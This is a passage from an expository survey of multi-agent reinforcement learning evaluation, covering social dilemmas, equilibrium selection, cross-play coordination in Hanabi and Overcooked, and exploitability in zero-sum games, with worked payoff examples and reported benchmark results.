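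Other researchers define a dilemma by its outcome. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) counts a game as a social dilemma if policies that agents optimise independently fail to maximise collective welfare. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) has a similar basic definition with three grades of strictness. In the strictest, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium while another reachable outcome has a higher total. These definitions don't require defining cooperation, but under the looser ones, poor learning can be misclassified as conflict, as with agents that never discover green mushrooms. Willis and colleagues use "strict" differently, reserving "strict social dilemma" for games in which defecting is always better for the individual.

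All these tests are simplest when the agents are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends the 2017 inequalities to agents with different payoffs by giving each agent its own R, S, T and P and requiring every agent's values to satisfy the inequalities. This covers some asymmetric games that the original version can't classify.

### Matching grid environments to classical games

SocialJax is a collection of nine environments, mostly fast reimplementations of Melting Pot games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assigns each environment to a classical dilemma and draws its Schelling diagram. The cooperators in the diagrams are agents trained with a common reward, and the defectors are agents trained with individual rewards. The table lists the assignments beside the findings reported from the diagrams.

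| Environment | Assigned to | Temptation in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | Chicken | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt | Mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt | Fear |
| Commons Harvest (three maps) | Tragedy of the commons | Fear |
| Clean Up | Tragedy of the commons | Greed |

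A Prisoner's Dilemma should show both fear and greed, Chicken only greed, and a Stag Hunt only fear. Of the five environments assigned to one of these games, only Gift Refinement shows the expected pattern. In Gift Refinement, each token an agent gives away becomes three, so everyone gains if gifts are returned. Coop Mining shows greed, which a Stag Hunt should not, although its rewards resemble a Stag Hunt's: agents can mine iron alone for 1 or gold together for 8 each. When the others concentrate on gold, they neglect the iron, so an agent that mines iron earns more than one that joins them.

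The assignments describe the idea behind each environment, while the diagrams show what particular trained policies earned. The diagrams are the better guide for choosing a test, though they can mislead too. Coins is simple enough to check by hand. Two agents share a room in which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each agent. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. For any single coin, an agent gains 1 by taking its partner's coin, whatever the partner does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet the diagram shows an agent earning more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. Perhaps the common-reward policies were also better at collecting coins, which would hide the greed.

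The reward-sharing results for Coins agree with the hand calculation. An agent that keeps a share s of its reward gains s and loses 2(1 − s) when it takes its partner's coin, so it should stop taking those coins once s falls below 2/3. In SocialJax, the mean return was 39 with individual rewards, 93 at s = 0.8, 162 at s = 2/3 and 164 with a common reward.

### Why the same environment can get different results

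The learning method affects which policies a tester has to work with. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. A larger network helps agents learn the harder skill, which is aiming the beam at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. The same learner can therefore come to defect in one environment and cooperate in another with the same payoff table, because the table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

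What counts as cooperation or defection also differs between studies. In SocialJax's Clean Up, agents with individual rewards earned nothing, and the defectors do not clean. The defectors in Willis and colleagues (2025) do clean the river, because they learned to while training alone before meeting co-players, but they tend to wait until it is dirtier than the cooperators would allow. Both studies find a dilemma in Clean Up, but SocialJax measures the temptation never to clean, while Willis and colleagues measure the temptation to clean late. The diagrams in Willis and colleagues use only one trained group for each kind of policy, so they don't show how much the lines would vary between training runs.

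Environments with the same name can also have different rules. In SocialJax's Commons Harvest, the regrowth probabilities are 0.001, 0.005 and 0.025 with one, two, and at least three apples nearby. These are between a fifth and a half of the probabilities in the 2018 version. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, count apples within a radius of 3 instead of 2, and in one experiment they make the cleaning beam in Clean Up fail half the time.

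These differences may explain why agents needed to share more of their reward in some studies than in others. On the open map of SocialJax's Commons Harvest, seven agents that each kept a quarter of their reward reached a mean return of 283, compared with 420 under a common reward. In the 2025 study, agents in Commons Harvest already reached their best result when they kept 0.29 of their reward. The two studies also used different training procedures, so the regrowth rate may not be the only cause. Their results for Clean Up are closer, since SocialJax's best result came at a share of 0.25.

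A published result for one environment is weak evidence about a modified version with the same name. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) used different environment settings for its human experiment and its computer model, so it tested each version separately. It used Schelling diagrams and a regression that doesn't require dividing individuals into cooperators and defectors. In a dilemma, the regression should show that individuals who contribute more earn less than others, while groups that contribute more earn more.

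## What counts as success when agents want the same outcome

In a common-reward game, every agent receives the same return, so the joint policy with the highest expected return is best for all of them. In a no-conflict game with unequal rewards, all agents still rank the same joint policies highest, so those policies also maximise the total return, whatever units each agent's rewards are in.

Finding such a policy would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if one program chose every agent's actions, but separate learners each control only their own part of the joint action. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the team as one decision-maker gives the right value for the best return but loses information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick. Separate learners can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. Equilibrium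 selection is the problem of which equilibrium the agents end up in.

### Why learning drifts towards the safe equilibrium

In one version of the Stag Hunt, two agents get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. At the start of training, policies are close to random. Against a partner that plays each action half the time, hunting the stag earns 4 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 2 on average, and hunting hares earns 3 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 2.5. Each agent therefore hunts hares more often, which makes hunting the stag even less rewarding for its partner. Christianos and colleagues use this feedback loop to explain why agents trained with standard methods end up with 2 each instead of 4.

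If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag earns 4p on average and hunting the hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Hunting the stag is better only if p is above 2/3. Two identical learners will learn to hunt stags together if they start above 2/3 and will end up hunting hares if they start below it. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

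Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because it gives every player a higher reward, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions and two matching equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner that chooses at random. Noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, a tendency that Garrido-Merchán lists among the known failures of multi-agent learning.

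Not every Stag Hunt has this difficulty. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, two hare hunters get only 1 each, so both actions earn an average of 2 against a partner who picks at random, and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Learning to hunt stag is therefore easier in this version than in one where hunting hare is risk-dominant.

### The Climbing and Penalty games

Two common-reward games from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, have become standard tests of equilibrium selection. Each cell gives the reward that both agents receive. This is the Climbing game:

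| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, agent 1 averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. Agent 2 averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore start by playing C. Once agent 1 mostly plays C, agent 2 does better with B, which earns 6 instead of 5. Agent 1 then does better by switching to B too, which earns 7. They stop there, because an agent that tries A alone gives them both −30. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path.

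In the Penalty game, k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | k | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 10 | 0 | k |

If the partner chooses at random, A and C are each worth (10 + k)/3 on average and B is worth 2/3, so B looks best whenever k is below −8. Agents that ignore the penalty still have to settle on one of (A, C) and (C, A), which are equally good.

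Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made learners less likely to reach the best equilibria. They compared independent learners, which estimate the value of their own actions, with joint-action learners, which estimate the value of each joint action and track how often the partner has played each of its actions. The extra information helped only a little, because a joint-action learner still weights the joint values by its partner's past behaviour, which gives roughly the same averages as an independent learner's estimates. Both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium if exploration fades appropriately, but it need not be the best one.

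More modern methods did no better in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. Agents played each game 25 times per episode, so the highest possible return was 275 in Climbing and 250 in Penalty. In Penalty with k = 0, all nine methods reached 250 or came within 0.02 of it. With k between −25 and −100, all nine got about 50, the return from playing (B, B) in every round. In Climbing, their averages ranged from 170 to 195, close to the 175 that (B, B) would give. *QSIM* (2026), a method for correcting overestimated values, includes Climbing as a test of escaping a decent but suboptimal outcome.

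### How Pareto Actor-Critic uses the no-conflict property

Claus and Boutilier also tried optimism, valuing each action by the best result it could bring if the partner matched it. This did badly in the Penalty game with k = −10, because A and C both looked worth 10 and the agents had no way to agree on which to play. When the agents instead weighted the optimistic value by how likely the partner seemed to match, or averaged it with the ordinary value, they reached a best equilibrium every time.

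Pareto Actor-Critic, by Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, brings this optimism to neural networks. In a no-conflict game, an agent's favourite outcomes are also its partners' favourites, so it can assume that they will do whatever is best for it. Formally, agent i looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

Gᵢ(πᵢ, π⁺₋ᵢ), where π⁺₋ᵢ ∈ arg max Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents, and the arg max is over those policies. Training repeats four steps:

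1. The agents act on their current policies, and the algorithm records what they observe, do and receive.
2. A "critic" network learns to estimate agent i's return after each combination of its own action and its partners' actions.
3. For each action available to agent i, the algorithm finds the partners' actions with the highest estimate.
4. An "actor" network, which represents agent i's policy, shifts towards the actions with the highest value under that assumption.

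In the Stag Hunt, the stag is then worth 4 and the hare 3, no matter how often the partner hunts hares. After training, each agent needs only its actor and its own observations.

Assuming the best at every step makes the critic overestimate returns. Christianos and colleagues therefore train it on the rewards the agents actually receive over several steps, plus an optimistic estimate of later rewards. In a foraging task, this worked well with 2, 5 or 10 steps, but a single step gave much lower returns.

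They compared the method with seven others. Friends-QL makes the same optimistic assumption but learns only action values. MAA2C and MAPPO are actor-critic methods that don't make this assumption, and VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX split a shared value between the agents. They also tested PACDCG, an approximation of their own method that needs less computation because it models interactions only between pairs of agents. On the two-by-two games, they compared the method with Friends-QL, MAA2C and IQL, in which each agent learns independently.

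| Test | Pareto Actor-Critic | Other notable results |
|---|---|---|
| 21 two-by-two no-conflict games | Best equilibrium in all 21 | Friends-QL: all 21; MAA2C and IQL: unreliable in 3 |
| Climbing, two agents | Best equilibrium | Also Friends-QL, QPLEX and PACDCG |
| Climbing, three agents | Best equilibrium | Also Friends-QL |
| Penalty, k = −100 | Best equilibrium | Also MAA2C, MAPPO, QPLEX and PACDCG |
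| Boulder Push (best possible return 1.35) | Highest return | VDN and QMIX finish the task but miscoordinate |
| Foraging with penalties, two agents (best 1) | Close to 1 | Only PACDCG is also well above 0 |
| Foraging with penalties, three agents (best 1) | Close to 1 | MAPPO and PACDCG: about 0.6 |

The larger environments penalize attempts to act alone. In Boulder Push, two agents push a boulder across an 8 × 8 grid. They get 0.1 for each joint push and lose 0.1 if one pushes alone. Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training because it kept trying to push before its partner had learned to help. In the foraging tasks, a successful pick-up earns a reward of 1, and every agent loses 0.6 for a failed attempt. When two agents are next to an item that needs both of them, trying to lift it has a positive expected reward for an agent only if its partner joins in with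 a probability above 0.375. A partner that chooses at random among four moves and "collect" joins in with a probability of only 0.2.

The 21 small games are a weak test of equilibrium selection, because fifteen of them have only one equilibrium. In the three games that MAA2C and IQL failed to solve reliably, the risky action gives a reward of 4 or 1 and the safe action gives 3 or 2. Both average 2.5 against a partner that acts at random, so learning does not initially favour the worse equilibrium. The harder games provide more convincing evidence, but they all have a common reward, so the only evidence for no-conflict games with unequal rewards comes from two-by-two games.

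Optimism alone can't explain the Penalty result, because it makes A and C equally attractive, yet Pareto Actor-Critic settled on one pairing while Friends-QL kept miscoordinating. Christianos and colleagues attribute the difference to the actor network. MAA2C and MAPPO also succeeded in Penalty, although they had failed in the earlier benchmark. The later study gave each agent its own network and started training with a large bonus for random behaviour, either of which may have helped.

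The search in step 3 is the method's main practical limit, since the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. PACDCG did learn two StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents, but other methods could solve them too, because neither task has a risky best outcome.

### Other approaches to equilibrium selection

Later work has tried to influence how partners learn instead of making optimistic assumptions about them. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) note that proofs of convergence near a stable equilibrium don't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. They add a correction to each agent's update that accounts for how its partners will learn. Under certain conditions, this makes the agents more likely to enter the basin of a chosen equilibrium. The correction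 then fades out, because keeping it could move the agents away from the equilibria of the original game.

A different approach lets agents read one another's policies. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models write policies as code and revise them in response to their partner's code. This method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. It also removes much of the original difficulty, since an agent no longer has to guess what its partner will do.

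### Why the same optimism fails in a conflict game

If agents have different favourite outcomes, each assumes the others will help it reach its own. In the table, "cooperate" in Battle of the Sexes means giving way, and "defect" means insisting on one's own favourite venue.

| Game | Best case if an agent cooperates | Best case if it defects | What two optimists get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1, 1 |
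| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0, 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1 | 2 | 0, 0 |

Both agents defect in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the equilibrium that ordinary learners would reach anyway. In Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by giving way.

Optimism can also fail when the agents share a best outcome but one of them has other best outcomes too. If agent 2 gets its maximum reward at both (A, A) and (A, B), it has no reason to prefer A to B, even if agent 1 gets its maximum only at (A, A).

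*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises the total return in general-sum games while limiting each agent's regret, which is how much that agent could have gained by acting differently. Limiting each agent's regret, rather than only the average, discourages solutions in which one agent makes most of the sacrifice.

### Credit assignment and value decomposition

When all agents receive the same reward, they have no conflicts of interest, but it is harder to tell which of them earned it. If three robots each receive a reward of 1 when one of them delivers a shelf, a robot that wandered about gets the same signal as the one that made the delivery. The problem of working out how much each agent contributed is called credit assignment.

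COMA compares the estimated value of the joint action with the average value expected under the agent's current policy, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. If the agent's choice made no difference, the two values are equal and the agent gets no credit. Papoudakis and colleagues found that these estimates varied widely and that COMA was among the weakest methods on most tasks.

Value decomposition instead learns a joint value and builds it from one value per agent. VDN simply adds them up:

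Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ).

When the team's value function is a sum with one term per agent, each agent can maximise its own term without consulting the others. With partial observability, each agent's term depends on its own observations instead of the state s. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network, but still requires that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action.

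A sum cannot represent a game in which the value of one agent's action depends heavily on what another does. If VDN is trained equally often on every cell of the Penalty game, its closest fit ranks each agent's actions by their average reward against a random partner. With k = −100, those averages are −30, 0.67 and −30, so both agents make the same mistake as separate learners and pick B. QPLEX can represent more kinds of interaction, which may be why it found the best equilibrium in the two-agent Climbing game and in Penalty.

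All of these decompositions start from a single joint value, which exists only if the agents share a reward. With unequal rewards, each agent has its own joint value. Summing the rewards gives a single joint value again but changes the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the summed rewards are 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. VDN can represent this exactly by giving each agent a value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both agents would learn to cooperate, but only because summing the rewards removes the incentive to defect.

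Value decomposition also needs rewards to arrive often enough to learn from. Papoudakis and colleagues report returns of 49.42 for MAPPO, 0.80 for VDN and 0.30 for QMIX on the smallest warehouse map ("Tiny") with four robots, where rewards are rare.

### Agents that work only with their training partners

An agent can reach the highest possible return with its training partner and still fail to work with anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together will agree on one of the nine and receive 1, but separately trained pairs have no reason to agree on the same one. Strangers who choose among the nine at random receive only 1/9 on average. They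 would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which stands out because it is the only one with a different reward.

Researchers therefore distinguish self-play scores, which agents get with the partners they trained with, from cross-play scores, which they get with partners from other training runs. For two joint policies π and σ in a two-player game, the cross-play score is

XP(π, σ) = ½ [J(π₁, σ₂) + J(σ₁, π₂)],

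where J is the expected shared return and the subscripts show which player's policy to use. Averaging over both seats matters because the players' roles may differ.

Hu and colleagues measured both scores in Hanabi, a card game in which players give hints about cards their partners can't see. The maximum score is 25. Their method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the card colours for each agent during training. A private code such as "a hint about blue means discard your first card" stops working because the partner may see a different colour. They added Other-Play to an existing method, SAD, with and without an extra task of predicting which cards are playable, and trained 12 models for each combination.

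| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods would look practically the same if judged by self-play scores alone. The relabelling requires a list of the game's symmetries and doesn't remove every private code. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

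Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with their best Other-Play agent and with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, so coordinating well with near-copies of itself did not ensure that it could coordinate with people.

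Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied people and self-play agents in Overcooked. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites their study as evidence that self-play agents come to depend on specialised habits that fail with human partners. As an alternative to self-play, Carroll and colleagues built a model of human play from recorded behaviour and trained an agent to respond to it.

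A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is not enough to show success either. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play for a method that avoids conventions, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. The gap almost disappears, partly because the self-play score is lower. When paired with bots that imitate human players, the two methods scored much closer to each other, at 13.10 and 12.18 respectively.

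### Partner results from 2025 and 2026

A simple change has since outperformed the specialised methods in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary independent learners with a larger bonus for keeping their actions random, then made each agent always take its most likely action. Cross-play between agents trained from different seeds was close to perfect and set a new record. In Overcooked, cross-play could keep improving up to a bonus weight of 0.5, whereas earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

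They also prove that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus makes every run converge to the same policy, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. But the policy need not be good. In the card game Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree led to very poor play.

Playing with people is still harder. Dizdarević and colleagues report that the best Hanabi agents average 24.61 in self-play, but describe play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as unsolved. Their challenge tests agents with four stand-ins for human players, which were trained to imitate more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi community and then improved by reinforcement learning with a penalty for deviating from human play. An entrant gets 1,000 evaluation games with them and can train on 3,079 published human games. The players in the data all follow one family of conventions,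 so a good score may not carry over to play with beginners.

Language models seem to have less trouble with unfamiliar partners, although their overall scores are lower. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Both are 2025 models, so these scores don't show what current ones can do.

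*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) improves cross-play in Overcooked by penalising selected states during training, so that agents practise coping with more kinds of coordination failure. On three additional kitchen layouts, cross-play performance was worst without the penalty and improved as the penalty grew, up to a point, after which it fell.

Other recent Overcooked results are not directly comparable because the rewards differ. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), both agents get 10 for a delivery, but each loses 0.2 for its own moves. Each agent therefore earns more if its partner does the walking, so the task is no longer common-reward. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much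 as their partners in an Overcooked-style game. That comparison shows which agent did better within a pair, whereas a cross-play score in a common-reward game measures how well the pair did together.

### What to report

Results should include the self-play return, the highest possible return and the scoring rule. Hu and colleagues let Hanabi players keep their points after a third mistake, while Dizdarević and colleagues give them 0, so the same game can receive very different scores. If rewards are unequal, results should include each agent's return as well as the total.

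Counting how many runs reached each equilibrium is useful because an average can hide differences between runs. In the Climbing benchmark, MAPPO and VDN both averaged 175. MAPPO had no spread between runs, so every run scored 175, the return for (B, B). VDN's reported spread of 54.77 matches the standard deviation of five runs scoring 275, 175, 175, 125 and 125, which would mean that one run found the best equilibrium. In larger environments, where nobody can list all the equilibria, researchers can count recognisable outcomes, such as successful joint lifts and failed solo attempts.

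Cross-play results are best reported next to self-play results, with a note on whether the partners differ from the agent by seed, network or training method, or are people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether partners from different seeds are a fair substitute for partners from independently written code. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play in Yokai and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Average cross-play was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so changing the code made almost no difference. This supports the easier test, which varies only the seed, for one method in one game, but it doesn't cover human partners or partners trained by other methods.

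Wolski and colleagues also warn against calculating error bars as if every pairing were independent. If eight seeds all play one another, each seed appears in many pairings, so a few weak seeds can lower the average. They use each seed in only one pairing per version for their error estimates.

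## What counts as success in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, every outcome has the same total return, so we cannot rank policies by social welfare. We cannot rank them by an agent's own return either, because it depends on the opponent. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, "always paper" wins every game against "always rock" and loses every game against "always scissors". Game theorists instead judge a policy by its return against the opponent that minimizes that return.

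### The minimax theorem, worked by hand

Suppose agent 1 has to announce its policy first, including the probabilities of any random choices, and agent 2 then picks the most damaging reply. Agent 1 should announce the policy with the best worst case. If agent 2 has to announce first, agent 1 gets to choose the reply. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference in a finite two-player zero-sum game:

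max min G₁(π₁, π₂) = min max G₁(π₁, π₂) = v,

where each "max" is over agent 1's policies and each "min" is over agent 2's. The number v is called the value of the game.

Take a version of Matching Pennies in which a match on heads is worth 3 instead of 1:

| | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 shows heads** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

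Without randomness, the payoffs depend on which agent announces its choice first. If agent 1 announces heads or tails first, agent 2 shows the opposite side and agent 1 gets −1. If agent 2 announces first, its best choice is tails, and agent 1 gets 1.

Suppose agent 1 shows heads with probability p. Its average reward is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 if agent 2 shows heads, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if agent 2 shows tails. Raising p increases the first average and lowers the second, so agent 1's worst-case average is highest when the two are equal. That happens at p = 1/3, where agent 1 averages 1/3 whatever agent 2 does. The same calculation for agent 2 also gives heads with probability 1/3, which limits agent 1's average to 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 1/3. Agent 1 should show heads only a third of the time, even though heads offers the largest reward. If it showed heads more often,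 agent 2 could bring its average below 1/3 by showing tails.

### Why any equilibrium will do

Three useful facts follow from the theorem.

- **All equilibria have the same value.** In an equilibrium (π₁, π₂), agent 1 gets the most that anyone can get against π₂, which is at least v. Agent 2 is also playing a best response, so agent 1 gets the least that π₁ can earn, which is at most v. Its return must be exactly v.
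- **An equilibrium policy guarantees its value.** The least that π₁ can earn is v, so agent 1 gets at least v against any opponent, including one it has never met.
- **Players can mix and match equilibrium policies.** Suppose agent 1 takes its policy from one equilibrium and agent 2 takes its policy from another. Agent 1 gets at least v and agent 2 concedes at most v, so the return is v and neither can gain by switching.

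These facts make self-play a sound training target. If two copies of an agent reach an equilibrium, it doesn't matter which equilibrium they reach or which opponent the agent later faces. But in common-reward games, agents can do very well with their training partners and fail in cross-play.

An equilibrium policy protects against strong opponents but may not take full advantage of weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often earns 0 on average against an opponent that always plays rock, while always playing paper earns 1.

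Self-play also has to reach the equilibrium, which simple learners may fail to do. In rock-paper-scissors, if each agent keeps switching to the best response, play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One remedy is to use the average of an agent's policies over training, which means picking one of its past policies at random before each game.

Two agents' average policies are close to an equilibrium if both agents have low regret, meaning that no fixed policy would have earned either of them much more during training. Suppose agent 1 earned g per game on average, agent 2 earned −g, and each has an average regret of at most ε. Then no policy earns agent 1 more than g + ε against agent 2's average policy, and agent 1's average policy earns at least g − ε against any opponent. If both agents use their average policies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. As average regret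 approaches zero, the average policies approach an equilibrium.

### Minimax-Q, the first reinforcement-learning version

Michael Littman brought this theory into reinforcement learning with an algorithm called minimax-Q, which he introduced in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). Ordinary Q-learning estimates a value for each of the agent's actions in a state and treats the largest as the value of the state. Minimax-Q estimates a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. These values form a payoff table for the state, which the algorithm solves for the best worst case:

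V(s) = max min Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o),

where the "max" is over the agent's action probabilities π and the "min" is over the opponent's actions. The solution supplies both a policy, which may be random, and the value of the state.

Littman tested the algorithm on a two-player football game on a 4 × 5 grid. He trained policies for a million steps against a random opponent or another learner of the same kind. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The table shows the share of completed games that each policy won.

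| Policy | Against a random player | Against a hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The last policy looks best until it plays its challenger, against which it wins no games. It happened to learn a perfect defence against the hand-written player. But its own attack was predictable, because Q-learning produces policies without randomness, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should have won about half their games against any challenger but did not, so they had not fully converged.

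### Flat learning curves and exploitability

In a common-reward game, a rising return during training is a sign of progress. In a zero-sum game, one agent's return is the negative of the other's, so if both agents improve at the same pace, both curves stay flat. Two bad agents can also produce flat curves. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players that always choose rock will draw every game.

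The standard alternative is exploitability, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define as

expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [max G₁(·, π₂) − min G₁(π₁, ·)].

The dot stands for the policy that a best-responding opponent chooses. Exploitability is the average return of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

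Suppose an agent plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An opponent earns ¼ − ½ = −¼ on average with rock, ¼ − ¼ = 0 with paper, and ½ − ¼ = ¼ with scissors. Scissors is the best response, so the exploitability is ½ [¼ − (−¼)] = ¼. Compare this policy with two others:

| Policy | Return against a copy of itself | Return against "always rock" | Exploitability |
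|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, the others a quarter each | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| All three equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-play returns don't distinguish the three policies at all, and testing them against "always rock" ranks them in exactly the wrong order for safety.

Published figures follow different conventions. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) distinguishes NashConv, the sum of every agent's possible gain from a best response, from the best-response gap, the largest of these gains. For the middle policy in the table, NashConv is ½ and the gap is ¼. Exploitability as defined above is half of NashConv, so a factor of two between papers may only be a difference in convention.

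Measuring exact exploitability takes a lot of computation because it requires finding a true best response. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does this in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. They used it to compare seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, which gradually shift a policy towards actions that earn more, matched or beat four more specialised methods. Many researchers had expected these ordinary methods to fail in self-play because of cycling. One likely reason they succeeded is that they were given a larger bonus for random behaviour than usual, the same kind of change that improved cross-play in Hanabi. Four of the five games are variants of small board games with hidden moves, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

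*GARIP* (2026) found that the benefit of a more elaborate method depends on the game. Its method, which keeps a policy close to a running average, helped where ordinary self-play cycled. In one board game where play did not cycle, ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit.

### Exploiters find weaknesses in very strong agents

Nobody can compute an exact best response in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use reinforcement learning and search to train an approximate best response to a fixed policy. Agents trained this way learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-type agent, a kind of program known for very strong play in chess and Go.

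Such a test gives only a lower limit on how exploitable an agent is, because a better exploiter might beat it more often. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the error can be. Diplomacy is a board game about controlling Europe, and "no-press" means that the players cannot talk. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. Yet one trained exploiter beat it in 77.0% of games and a better one in 90.5%, so a test with only the first would have considerably understated how exploitable DORA was.

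The gap between strength and exploitability also appears in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman program, without playing Go well. The opponents led KataGo into serious blunders, using a strategy that human experts could learn. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

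Human players can supplement an automatic exploiter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a population of opponents made agents for the fighting game Street Fighter harder to exploit, but that human players could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

### Fixed opponents, past opponents and people

Testing an agent against a fixed opponent takes little effort, and the learning curve then shows whether the agent is getting better at beating that opponent. But a random player soon becomes too easy to beat, as in Littman's football game, and an agent can score well against a stronger fixed opponent by finding a strategy that happens to work against it. Results are also hard to compare between papers that use different opponents.

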